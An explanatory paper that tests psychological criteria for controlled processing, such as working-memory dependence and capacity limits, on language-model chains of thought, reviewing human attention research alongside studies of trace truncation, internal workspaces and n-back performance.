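# Psychological criteria for controlled processing, tested on chain-of-thought in language models

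## The criteria for controlled processing, and how a language model writes a chain of thought

Cognitive psychologists distinguish controlled from automatic processing. Controlled processing is slow, serial and limited in capacity, and a person can stop it or direct it to a new goal. Automatic processing starts by itself when the right stimulus appears, takes up little capacity, and is hard to stop or redirect. In *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982) give keeping a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it as an example of controlled processing, and handling a fork at dinner as an example of automatic processing. They add that nearly every real task mixes the two, so the labels usually describe parts of a task rather than the whole task.

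Large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, now commonly write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This text resembles controlled processing in that it takes time, proceeds in steps and sometimes goes back to correct a mistake, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the model is using controlled processing. Psychologists had a similar problem with people, whose reports about their own thinking are an unreliable guide to how it works, so they designed tasks on which controlled and automatic processes should give different results. Those tasks can be adapted for language models.

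### Where the distinction comes from

Michael Posner and Charles Snyder gave the distinction between automatic and controlled processing its modern form in *Attention and Cognitive Control* (1975). On their account, a process is automatic if it occurs without intention, without conscious awareness, and without interfering with whatever else the person is doing. Any other process uses conscious attention, which has limited capacity.

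Two years later Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin quantified the idea in two papers about visual search. The abstract of the first, which Psychology Software Tools reprints, defines controlled processing as the temporary activation of a sequence of elements in memory. A person can set up such a sequence quickly, but it needs attention and usually runs serially. An automatic process activates a learned sequence, which then proceeds without the person's control.

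The second paper, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), restates the design. A participant first memorised one to four characters, the memory set, and then saw twenty displays, called frames, without a break between them. Each frame had four positions, of which one to four held a character and the rest held random dots. The participant had to detect any target, meaning a member of the memory set, that appeared. Half of the trials contained one target and half contained none. The load is the size of the memory set multiplied by the number of characters in a frame, which is also the number of comparisons needed to search one frame completely.

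The most important variable was the relation between targets and distractors (the characters the participant should ignore). Under consistent mapping, a character that served as a target never served as a distractor. For example, a participant might look for digits among consonants throughout the experiment, with 7, 4, 8 and 1 as the targets on one trial and other digits on the next. Under varied mapping, the same characters changed roles from trial to trial. In one sample sequence, the participant looks for M, J, D and G, and on the next trial M, D and G are distractors.

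Under varied mapping, accuracy depended strongly on load, and some conditions needed frames of several hundred milliseconds. Under consistent mapping, load made almost no difference, and even the hardest condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

A companion experiment showed a single frame per trial and measured response time. Its logic fits in one line:

response time = *a* + *b* × (number of comparisons)

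Here *a* is the time taken by everything that happens once per trial, such as seeing the display and pressing the button, and *b* is the time that one comparison takes. Suppose *a* is 400 milliseconds and *b* is 40. With one memorised character and one displayed character, there is one comparison and the response takes 440 milliseconds. With four of each and no target present, there are 16 comparisons and the response takes 1,040 milliseconds, so response time rises steeply with load. If *b* were 2 milliseconds, the same two trials would take 402 and 432 milliseconds, and a graph of response time against load would look flat.

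The equation also predicts what happens when a target is present. A person who checks one item at a time can stop on finding it, on average about halfway through. Sixteen possible comparisons shrink to 8.5, and the response takes 740 milliseconds. Response times should therefore climb about twice as fast with load on target-absent trials as on target-present trials. Schneider and colleagues report this two-to-one ratio for varied mapping. Under consistent mapping the size of the frame had no effect, the size of the memory set had little, and the two slopes were about equal. (The full model has one more term: participants seemed to check the whole frame against one memorised character before switching to the next, and each switch cost time as well.)

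The same contrast appears with meaningful material. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fisk and Schneider showed people one to four category names, then two words, and asked whether either word belonged to any of the categories. Under varied mapping, each extra category added 92 milliseconds to the response time when the answer was yes and 202 when it was no, compared with 2 and 10 under consistent mapping after training.

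The original design had a weakness. Under consistent mapping, the targets were also a different kind of character from the distractors, so digits might simply have stood out among letters. To test this, Shiffrin and Schneider reversed the roles for participants who had completed about 20,000 trials. Those who had always looked for consonants among digits now looked for digits among consonants. The targets and distractors still differed in category, but the estimated rate of detecting both of two targets fell from about 80% to about 20%. All the participants had predicted that nothing would change, and they were "startled and even dismayed". The automatic detection had therefore come from the consistent mapping rather than the difference in category.

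Controlled processing can also produce a flat slope. In a further experiment, Shiffrin and Schneider kept two groups of four consonants permanently apart, but chose at random on each trial which group supplied the targets. Every letter was sometimes a distractor, so automatic detection could not develop. After enough sessions, participants still did as well with four memorised letters as with two. The most likely explanation is that they had learned the groups as categories and now made one controlled comparison with the category instead of several with its members. A steep slope is ambiguous too. James Townsend showed in *A Note on the Identifiability of Parallel and Serial Processes* (1971) that a process which works on all items at once, but divides a fixed capacity among them, can mimic a serial one, so the two often cannot be distinguished by response times alone.

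### The five criteria

The five criteria used below come largely from Shiffrin and Schneider's lists of the properties of controlled and automatic processing. Each criterion has a standard test in humans.

The first criterion is dependence on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. Shiffrin and Schneider, who used the older term "short-term store", attributed the limits of controlled processes to the limits of this store. Researchers usually test for this dependence by having people hold other information in working memory while they do the task. Fisk and Schneider had people hold a string of digits while judging whether each of 16 words belonged to certain categories. Neither task suffered by more than 2% when the categories had been consistently trained, but people could not combine the tasks without loss when the categories varied.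 Researchers also measure working memory itself with complex span tasks, in which a person memorises a series of items while doing sums or reading sentences in between (Barrett, Tugade and Engle, 2004, *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Dual-Process Theories of the Mind*).

A process has limited capacity if performance drops as the amount of work grows. This criterion is closely related to dependence on working memory but separate from it, since a process depends on working memory if it needs the store at all. Experimenters test for limited capacity by increasing the number of items, or by adding a second task and comparing performance with each task done alone. Schneider and Fisk asked participants to search both diagonals of a display at once. When both searches used varied mapping, sensitivity dropped by 10 to 15 percent on each diagonal, and extended training did not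 remove the deficit. When one of the two used consistent mapping, participants did both without noticeable loss.

A process has serial order if each step starts only after the previous one ends. The classic test is the search slope, though Townsend showed that parallel processing can produce the same slope. Tasks in which a later step needs the result of an earlier one provide stronger evidence, because the order then affects accuracy as well as time.

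Interruptibility means that a person can stop the process or change it partway. Shiffrin and Schneider held that automatic processes run to completion once they start. The standard measure is the stop-signal task, in which people respond as fast as they can to a stimulus, but on some trials hear a tone shortly after it that signals them to withhold the response. The experimenter varies the delay of the tone to find the point beyond which people can no longer stop.

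The last criterion is sensitivity to goals and instructions. The experimenter keeps the stimuli the same, changes the task, and looks for a change in processing. Automatic detection does badly on this test. In one experiment, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four people on two fixed sets of consonants, then swapped the sets and told them about the swap. Their hit rate fell below its level at the start of training. They had needed about 900 trials to reach 90% the first time, and they needed about 2,100 to reach it again. In another experiment, which Schneider and colleagues recount, old targets appeared in irrelevant positions that participants had been told to ignore, and still made them miss the real targets. The Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, relies on the same insensitivity to instructions.

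Even in the original theory, a controlled process need not satisfy all five criteria. Shiffrin and Schneider separated "accessible" control processes, such as rehearsing a list, from "veiled" ones, such as the rapid comparison of items in short-term store. Veiled processes run too fast for people to notice, and verbal instructions hardly change them. The controlled search central to the 1977 experiments is serial and limited in capacity, but instructions have little effect on its individual comparisons.

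### Why each criterion needs its own test

The social psychologist John Bargh drew up the best-known list of features in *The Four Horsemen of Automaticity* (1994): awareness, intention, efficiency and control. People are unaware of a fully automatic process, do not intend it, need little attention for it, and cannot stop it. Efficiency corresponds roughly to the capacity criterion above, control to interruptibility, and intention to sensitivity to goals. Awareness has no counterpart among the five criteria.

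There is good reason to leave awareness out of the criteria, even for people. Barrett and colleagues restate Bargh's features as subjective experiences (people feel that they are aware, that they are the agent, that they are making an effort, that they could resist), then argue that these feelings and the actual control of attention vary independently. Goal-directed attention can shape people's perception before they have any experience of it. A person's sense of being in control is therefore weak evidence of controlled processing, and a model's written statement that it is thinking carefully is unlikely to be better evidence.

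The broader objection is that the features do not reliably occur together. Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer argued this in *Automaticity: A Theoretical and Conceptual Analysis* (2006), and Moors updated the argument in *Automaticity* (2016). Part of her argument is about definitions. In her account, a person controls a process when they have a goal about the process and that goal causes the state it describes to come about. The goal may be to carry out the process or to prevent, change or stop it. An efficient process requires little attention, and a fast one takes little time. None of these definitions implies another, so only empirical evidence could show that the features coincide.

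Moors also argues from evidence that goals are not necessary for attention. One case of attention moving without a goal is enough to show this, and she cites several, including experiments in which the sudden appearance of an object draws attention that no goal had directed there. She also proposes that factors such as time, attention and the intensity of a stimulus can compensate for each other, so a process that has little time may still succeed if it gets more attention. If so, how automatic a process looks depends partly on the conditions of the test.

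In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and Bargh himself objected to sorting all mental processes into two types, each with its own set of features, when nobody had shown that the features in each set occur together.

Schneider and Shiffrin's own findings partly support the opposite view, since several markers did change together in visual search. Schneider and colleagues report that alcohol lowered detection by 2.2% under consistent mapping and by 9.6% under varied mapping, as expected if only varied mapping depended on a single limited resource. But this shows a cluster within one family of tasks, after heavy training of one particular kind. It does not justify inferring the other features from the presence of one in a new system. The inference would be weaker still for language models, which are built so differently from brains, and the only safe course is to test each criterion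 separately.

### How a language model produces a trace

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context is all the text it can read at a given moment, which consists of the question, any instructions, and what the model has written so far.

To produce the next token, the model performs a forward pass. It converts each token in the context into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, the computation at one position can draw on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, which is not closely related to attention in psychology. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, often partly at random, and appends it to the context, and the next forward pass begins. Because of this randomness, the same question can lead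 to different texts on different runs, so experimenters usually need many runs for reliable measurements.

A standard model uses the same number of layers for every token, so an easy word gets as many steps of computation as the last digit of a hard multiplication. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Asked for 47 × 36, it may write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the sum is 1,692. No single forward pass has to do the whole calculation, because later passes can use the 1,410 and 282 already in the context. They can also use the internal numbers computed at earlier positions, which may carry information that the words do not. A written step may therefore be part of the calculation, or it may only accompany a calculation done elsewhere in the network.

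A reasoning trace is the text of one particular chain of thought. A base model, trained only to predict text, can produce one if the prompt encourages it, and so can an instruction-tuned model, which is further trained to follow requests. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many solutions, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results, such as correct answers to mathematical problems. Special markers often separate the trace from the answer.

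A question such as "is the model's processing serial?" can therefore be about a single forward pass or about the whole trace, and the answers can differ. Within a forward pass, the layers run in sequence, but each layer does many computations in parallel, and the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the pass can perform. A trace has no such fixed limit, so it can run to thousands of tokens, return to earlier steps, and abandon an approach. A trace could behave like controlled processing even if every forward pass that produced it behaved like automatic processing. Much confusion comes from using evidence about forward passes in arguments about traces, or the reverse.

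### What counts as meeting a criterion

A language model seems to meet some of the five criteria, such as seriality, just by the way it generates text. It produces tokens one after another whether or not any step of the reasoning uses the step before, so the order of the tokens is not evidence of serial reasoning. A model that recited a nursery rhyme before every answer would also produce its tokens one after another.

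Each criterion has a trivial version, which is true of any text a language model generates, and a version that an experiment could show to be false. A criterion therefore counts as met in these tests only where the model could have failed it.

| Criterion | True of any generated text | What a model could fail to show |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on working memory | The trace stays in the context while the model writes its answer | The answer gets worse when an experimenter removes or damages the written steps |
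| Limited capacity | The context has a maximum length | Accuracy falls as the load rises, well within that length |
| Serial order | Tokens appear one at a time | Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so that their order matters |
| Interruptibility | An operator can halt the software at any token | The model takes up a correction that arrives partway and drops its earlier line |
| Sensitivity to goals and instructions | A different prompt usually gives a different text | The reasoning changes in the way that the instruction asks |

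The wording of a trace is weak evidence for all five criteria. Language models learn from human writing, which includes people hesitating and correcting themselves as they work through problems. A trace that contains "wait, that is wrong" may record a real correction, or it may reproduce a common phrase before an answer the model would have given anyway. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the trace, the load or the instruction and observe the effect on the answer.

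The rule also applies when a process fails a criterion. In a standard model, a forward pass always runs through all its layers, and no instruction can arrive while it is running. No experiment on such a model could have shown a pass being interrupted, so the lack of interruption is not evidence that the pass is automatic.

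## Working-memory dependence: removing and damaging the written steps

Psychologists usually test for working-memory dependence by adding a second task that occupies working memory. This should impair controlled reasoning but spare automatic responses. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich make the need for working memory part of the definition of controlled reasoning. They treat most other features, including slowness and serial order, as typical but not required.

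Wim De Neys applied the test to logic in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006). Participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises while remembering a pattern of dots. In some arguments, logic and belief conflicted. For example, "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Remembering the dots made people worse at these arguments but had little effect when logic and belief gave the same answer. Psychologists call this selective interference. A second task might distract people enough to make them worse at everything, so the evidence for working-memory dependence comes from the difference between the two kinds of argument.

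How the load impairs performance is less clear. Barrett and colleagues argue that span tasks mainly measure how well a person keeps attention on one thing despite competition, rather than how many items the person can hold in memory. On that view, the dots interfere because they take up attention, and when attention runs short, the person gives a less appropriate response.

A language model could keep its intermediate results in the text of the trace or in its internal activations, the lists of numbers that each forward pass computes. Text is much easier to delete and edit, so most experiments have started with the text.

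### Answering without the steps

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used cognitive reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer that a person can correct with a little thought. One problem asks when a cave was half full of bats if the colony doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. The researchers prepared 150 new problems, 50 of each of three types, to reduce the chance that a model had memorised the answers. People got 38% right and gave the tempting answer 55% of the time.

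ChatGPT-4 solved about 95% of the problems and usually wrote out its steps. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, the written steps disappeared. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only to 88%, while tempting wrong answers rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5, which had solved 59% of the problems with steps, showed no significant change.

Hagendorff and colleagues compare the context to a notepad that gives a model an external short-term memory. They conclude that the models had "well-developed intuition" for these problems, since the models did nearly as well without the notepad. Results from an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, support this reading. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on one type of problem after two solved examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems after seven.

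But the examples also reveal a weakness in the test, because every doubling problem can be solved by subtracting one from the number in the question. A model that has picked up this rule has nothing to store, so its success without steps is weak evidence about problems that do need intermediate results. When the researchers instead told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%. Its other errors rose from 15% to 43%, so writing steps reduced tempting answers more than it increased correct ones.

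### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Asking for a short answer removes the steps but also changes the instruction. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoided changing the instruction by editing traces that a model had already written. Their main model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they tested it on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences.

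In the truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer. They then plotted how often this matched the answer after the full trace, and measured the area above the resulting curve. An area of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer, and larger areas mean more dependence on the text. In the inserted-error test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and computed the same measure. Their results for four of the tasks show how much the dependence varied:

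| Task | Area, truncation | Area, inserted error | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but almost never on easy science questions. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the model's answer but hardly improved its accuracy. This still counts as dependence under the working-memory criterion, which doesn't require the steps to improve accuracy.

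Inserting errors is more informative than cutting the trace short, because truncation removes stored results but also leaves the model fewer forward passes before it answers. An inserted error changes the content and still lets the model keep writing. In one algebra problem, the researchers changed 24% to 20% in an early sentence. The model carried the wrong figure forward and reached 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, it picked another wrong answer, 4.67%.

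In a test of whether the exact wording mattered, a model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of each trace, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy barely changed, so the benefit of the steps probably came from their meaning rather than from information hidden in the phrasing.

Dependence on the written steps also varied with how difficult the task was for the model. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models relied less on the steps, and models of any size relied less on them when the sums were easier. An experiment that uses easy problems will therefore find little dependence.

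### Which sentences matter

Today's reasoning models write far longer traces, so researchers can ask which parts of a trace the models use. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

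For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something new from that point. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers:

importance of a sentence = *D*(answers after a different sentence, answers after the original sentence)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Sentences that stated a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, had the largest effect on the answer, while those that did a calculation or recalled a fact had less effect. A second model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

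One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that ended in the correct answer rose sharply. Forcing an answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

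This measure captures how much a sentence steers the reasoning, not how much the model relies on it to store information. For example, the model later calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal. If the sentence stating this were removed, the model could recalculate the figure, so the sentence would get a low score even though the next calculation needs the figure.

Bogdan and colleagues' third method is closer to a memory test. They left a sentence in the trace but blocked all later tokens from attending to it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the base-16 problem, this linked the sentence that stated 419,430 to the later sentences that introduced a check of the figure and confirmed it. The results correlated with those from the resampled continuations in 19 of the 20 traces, although the average correlation was only 0.20. The researchers warn that blocking creates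 a situation unlike any in the model's training, so some of the change may be general disturbance.

The model also has components that specialise in reading back. Some of its heads, the small units that carry out attention, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also found that many influential sentences were planning or self-reflective, but it selected them with this same attention measure, so it adds no separate evidence that they affect the answer. Bogdan and colleagues tested the heads causally by switching off 512 of the model's 1,920. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the specialised heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads off, the figures were 49% and 53%, too close to show a clear difference, so the specialisation seems to be real but modest.

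### Why a written trace is not working memory

These experiments show that models can depend heavily on their written steps. The tests can also give a negative result, as they did on the easy science questions. But unlike the contents of human working memory, the text of a trace does not fade, and the model can reread all of it at every token.

Removing the trace from a model is like taking away the paper a person is using to multiply large numbers. The person also does worse, but the paper is not working memory. Working memory holds the digit that the person carries between reading one column and writing the next.

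In memory experiments, context alone did not give language models a human-like memory limit. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gave nine models tasks from human memory research, and they scored close to the maximum. To make a model imitate people, the researchers had to build a separate memory module that held about four chunks of information and make the model answer from that module alone.

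The closer comparison with human working memory is therefore with whatever a model can hold without writing it down.

### Holding something unwritten

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models tasks in which the item to remember never appears in the text. In the simplest task, the experimenter tells the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and then asks whether it is a particular number. Each conversation tests only one number, and each number gets 200 trials. If the model has picked a number and answers honestly, the probability of "yes" for each number equals the probability that the model picked it, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1.

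For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models said "no" to almost everything, including whichever number they had supposedly chosen. A few models came close to 1, including a version of GPT-4o that scored 1.085, but that result depended on the range. The same model scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. The test can show that a model held no number, but a total of 1 would not show that it held one, because a model that held none and said "yes" at random one time in ten would get the same score.

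A second task was a version of Twenty Questions. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The game ended if the answers ruled out every object on a list of 60. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of the games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the missing internal store, but their control experiment weakens that explanation. When they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings for size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Those failures must have another cause, such as errors in the comparisons, because the model no longer had to remember the object.

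The last task is based on a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to copy, move and remove them. One number is set aside along the way, and if the steps are done correctly, the last one remaining matches it. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 reported matching numbers in 2.7% of trials, and the best model did so in 26%. A prompt to reason in writing raised DeepSeek-V3 to 32%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got all 150 trials right. Writing had a large effect on a task that people would do in their heads, although a model could also pass by giving the same number twice. Success with a trace also doesn't show that the model had held the four numbers all along, since it could invent them at the end and then work through the steps in writing.

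Huang and colleagues conclude that language models lack a lasting internal state, but their results support only the narrower claim that the models they tested did not settle on an arbitrary choice and keep it. Later forward passes can access activations from earlier positions, so the basic design allows a model to store a choice there.

### A store inside the network

Newer evidence suggests that models do hold some unwritten information while they work. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this information in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel and a small shared workspace whose contents are available for speech, reasoning and control.

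The researchers started with information that a model is ready to put into words. They took the activation *h* at a middle layer and asked how a small change in it would affect the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones:

*J* = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in *h*)

Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by *J* and converting the result to word scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and they call the part of the model's internal activity that it identifies the J-space.

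The J-space does more than prepare speech. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still speak fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at complex internal reasoning. This resembles the selective interference that defines working-memory dependence in people.

Damage of this kind may occur simply because difficult tasks are more fragile. An experiment described in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is harder to explain that way. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language of the passage, the model answered French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. General damage would produce random mistakes, whereas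 these answers followed from the substituted idea, and the routine task of continuing the passage was unaffected.

The model can also keep something in the J-space while writing about something else. In one experiment, it silently worked out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the J-space contained first 9 and then 7. In a dual-task test, Gurnee's team also found that holding a concept in mind made the model moderately worse at arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limit resembles the human one. Their sympathy for the comparison is unsurprising. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states that Anthropic invited their comments and that their theory inspired much of the work.

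These findings can be reconciled with the number-guessing failures. The 9 and the 7 follow from the prompt, so the model can recompute them at any position, whereas nothing in the prompt determines which number from 1 to 10 to pick. A model may be able to keep a derived result active without being able to commit to an arbitrary one. The two teams also tested different models, which could also explain the discrepancy. Running the number game on a model while reading its J-space would help separate these explanations.

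The model's working memory therefore seems to be divided. Short calculations can run on internal activity, while long ones rely on the text, which keeps results available for as long as the model needs them. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain's workspace sustains itself through recurrent loops. A single forward pass has no such loops, so a model gets one only by producing text and reading it back.

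### A dual-task experiment for models

Most of the tests above remove or alter what the model has stored. The human test instead fills working memory with other material and leaves the task unchanged. A full version for language models would cross three factors: a memory load or none, easy or hard problems, and answers with or without written steps.

The load could be a few unrelated words that the model must keep in mind, without writing them, until it has answered. The J-lens could show whether the words stay active during each sentence of the trace, and whether the model drops them when a problem gets hard. This would be a better check than recall at the end, because the model could reread the words in the prompt. The no-load prompt would contain the same words with an instruction to ignore them, so that the two prompts matched in length and content.

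The easy and hard problems should look alike, as they could in a format based on Hagendorff and colleagues' problems. If a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, the camera costs $0.20, and the tempting answer of $0.40 is wrong. If the potato instead costs $1, $0.40 is correct. Current models have probably seen many problems like this, so the experiment would need new puzzles in which an obvious shortcut works in one version and fails in the other.

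The quantity of interest is the difference between two drops in accuracy:

selective interference = (drop under load on hard problems) − (drop under load on easy problems)

The comparison between answers with and without steps would then help to locate the store:

| Result without steps | Result with steps | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Load hurts hard problems more | Load has little effect | Silent reasoning needs an internal store, and the text can replace it |
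| Load hurts hard problems more | Load hurts hard problems more | Written reasoning also draws on the internal store, as human reasoning on paper does |
| Load hurts both kinds equally | Load hurts both kinds equally | The extra instruction disturbs the model in general |
| Load has little effect | Load has little effect | The load was too small, or the model does not use the same store for both tasks |

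The second row would be the best evidence that a chain of thought meets the criterion in the human sense.

Comparing drops in percentages can mislead. Suppose load lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on easy problems and from 70% to 51% on hard ones. The second drop looks almost twice as large, but in both cases the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of about 2.25. The experimenters would need to compare odds as well as percentages. They would also need to choose easy problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, because if the model never fails them, the experimenters can't tell whether the load had no effect on those problems or an effect too small to show.

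## Capacity limits: digit span, n-back and interference tests

People can repeat only a short list of items after hearing it once. George Miller put the limit at about seven in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that the underlying limit is about four, and that people exceed it by rehearsing items and grouping them into larger units. Digit span, a common clinical measure, is the longest string of digits a person can repeat. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites norms that average about seven digits in the original order and five in reverse.

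A language model can reread the digits in its context, so repeating them mostly tests copying. Tasks in which the relevant items keep changing are more informative, and the n-back task is the one researchers have used most.

### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. Here is a 2-back example:

| Letter shown | Z | X | Z | Q | X |
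|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter two places back | none | none | Z | X | Z |
| Correct response | no match | no match | match | no match | no match |

The last letter, X, is the difficult one because it appeared recently, but three places back instead of two. The correct response is therefore "no match". Psychologists call such a letter a lure. To reject lures, a person has to keep the last two letters in order and drop the older one whenever a new letter arrives.

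Researchers usually score the task by sensitivity, written *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches the person calls matches. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2, someone with 69% and 31% has a *d′* of about 1, and someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0.

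Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 the *n*-back task, with 50 sequences of 24 letters for each value of *n* from 1 to 3. Eight letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time but have a *d′* of 0. GPT-3.5's *d′* fell as *n* rose. At 3-back it was about 1, the level the researchers had chosen to mark a capacity limit. People also perform much worse when *n* reaches 3.

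The decline persisted across several changes to the task and its instructions. In one version, the model received feedback after every letter. In another, it had to ignore random symbols around the letter, which lowered its scores further. In a third, the prompt asked the model to think step by step, but to give its answer before its reasoning. The reasoning could not affect the answer, so the result provides little evidence about chain of thought. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but the researchers did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost, so they could not establish its limit.

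### Finding the right letter and misreading it

A model with the whole sequence in its context has no obvious reason to get worse at the n-back task as *n* grows. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do the task. The networks learned to direct attention to the letter *n* places back. Their attention was more spread out when *n* was larger, and Gong and Zhang suggested that this caused the capacity limit.

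Gong later found that this explanation holds only for very shallow networks. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their median *d′* fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to 79% of lures one place away from the target position, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

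Blurred attention seems to explain few of the models' missed matches. Gong found that the most important attention heads were off target in only 16% of misses at 2-back and 8% at 4-back. With lures, the heads did usually attend to the lure, as expected of heads that find matching letters. But the models' internal activations also contained the information needed to reject it. A simple classifier trained on those activations recognised 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches at 2-back.

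Gong then changed the computation directly. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised *d′* by a median of only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the target raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*. In the largest model, *d′* at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38. The experimenter has to know the target to do this, so it tests the cause but is not a practical remedy. The improvement shows that the other letters interfere with the decision even when the model has found the right one.

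The limit also doesn't apply to all transformers. A network with one attention layer got worse with larger *n*, but when Gong trained two-layer networks on the task, most showed no decline up to 6-back, even though they were much smaller than the large models that fail at it.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still show the decline, at least when they answer immediately. De Langis and colleagues tested six models released in 2024, which got between 67% and 85% right at 3-back, compared with about 75% for people. Neither their study nor Gong's reports n-back scores for reasoning models, so these results don't show whether a model's written reasoning has the same limit.

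### Large spans and weak control

For a broader measure than n-back, De Langis and colleagues gave a set of standard tests to six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 30 versions of the prompt to reduce the influence of wording. Two of the tests were complex span tasks, in which the model has to remember a list of items and, between them, check sums (operation span) or judge whether sentences make sense (reading span).

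| Test | Accuracy of the six models | Approximate human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span, 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Backward digit span, 15 digits | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting, human-style instructions | 12–32% | 77% |

The researchers found no upper limit on forward digit span. Reversing the digits was much harder. Qwen2-7B could copy 50 digits but could not reverse 15 at all. The models' capacity therefore depends heavily on what they have to do with the items, so no single number like Miller's seven describes it.

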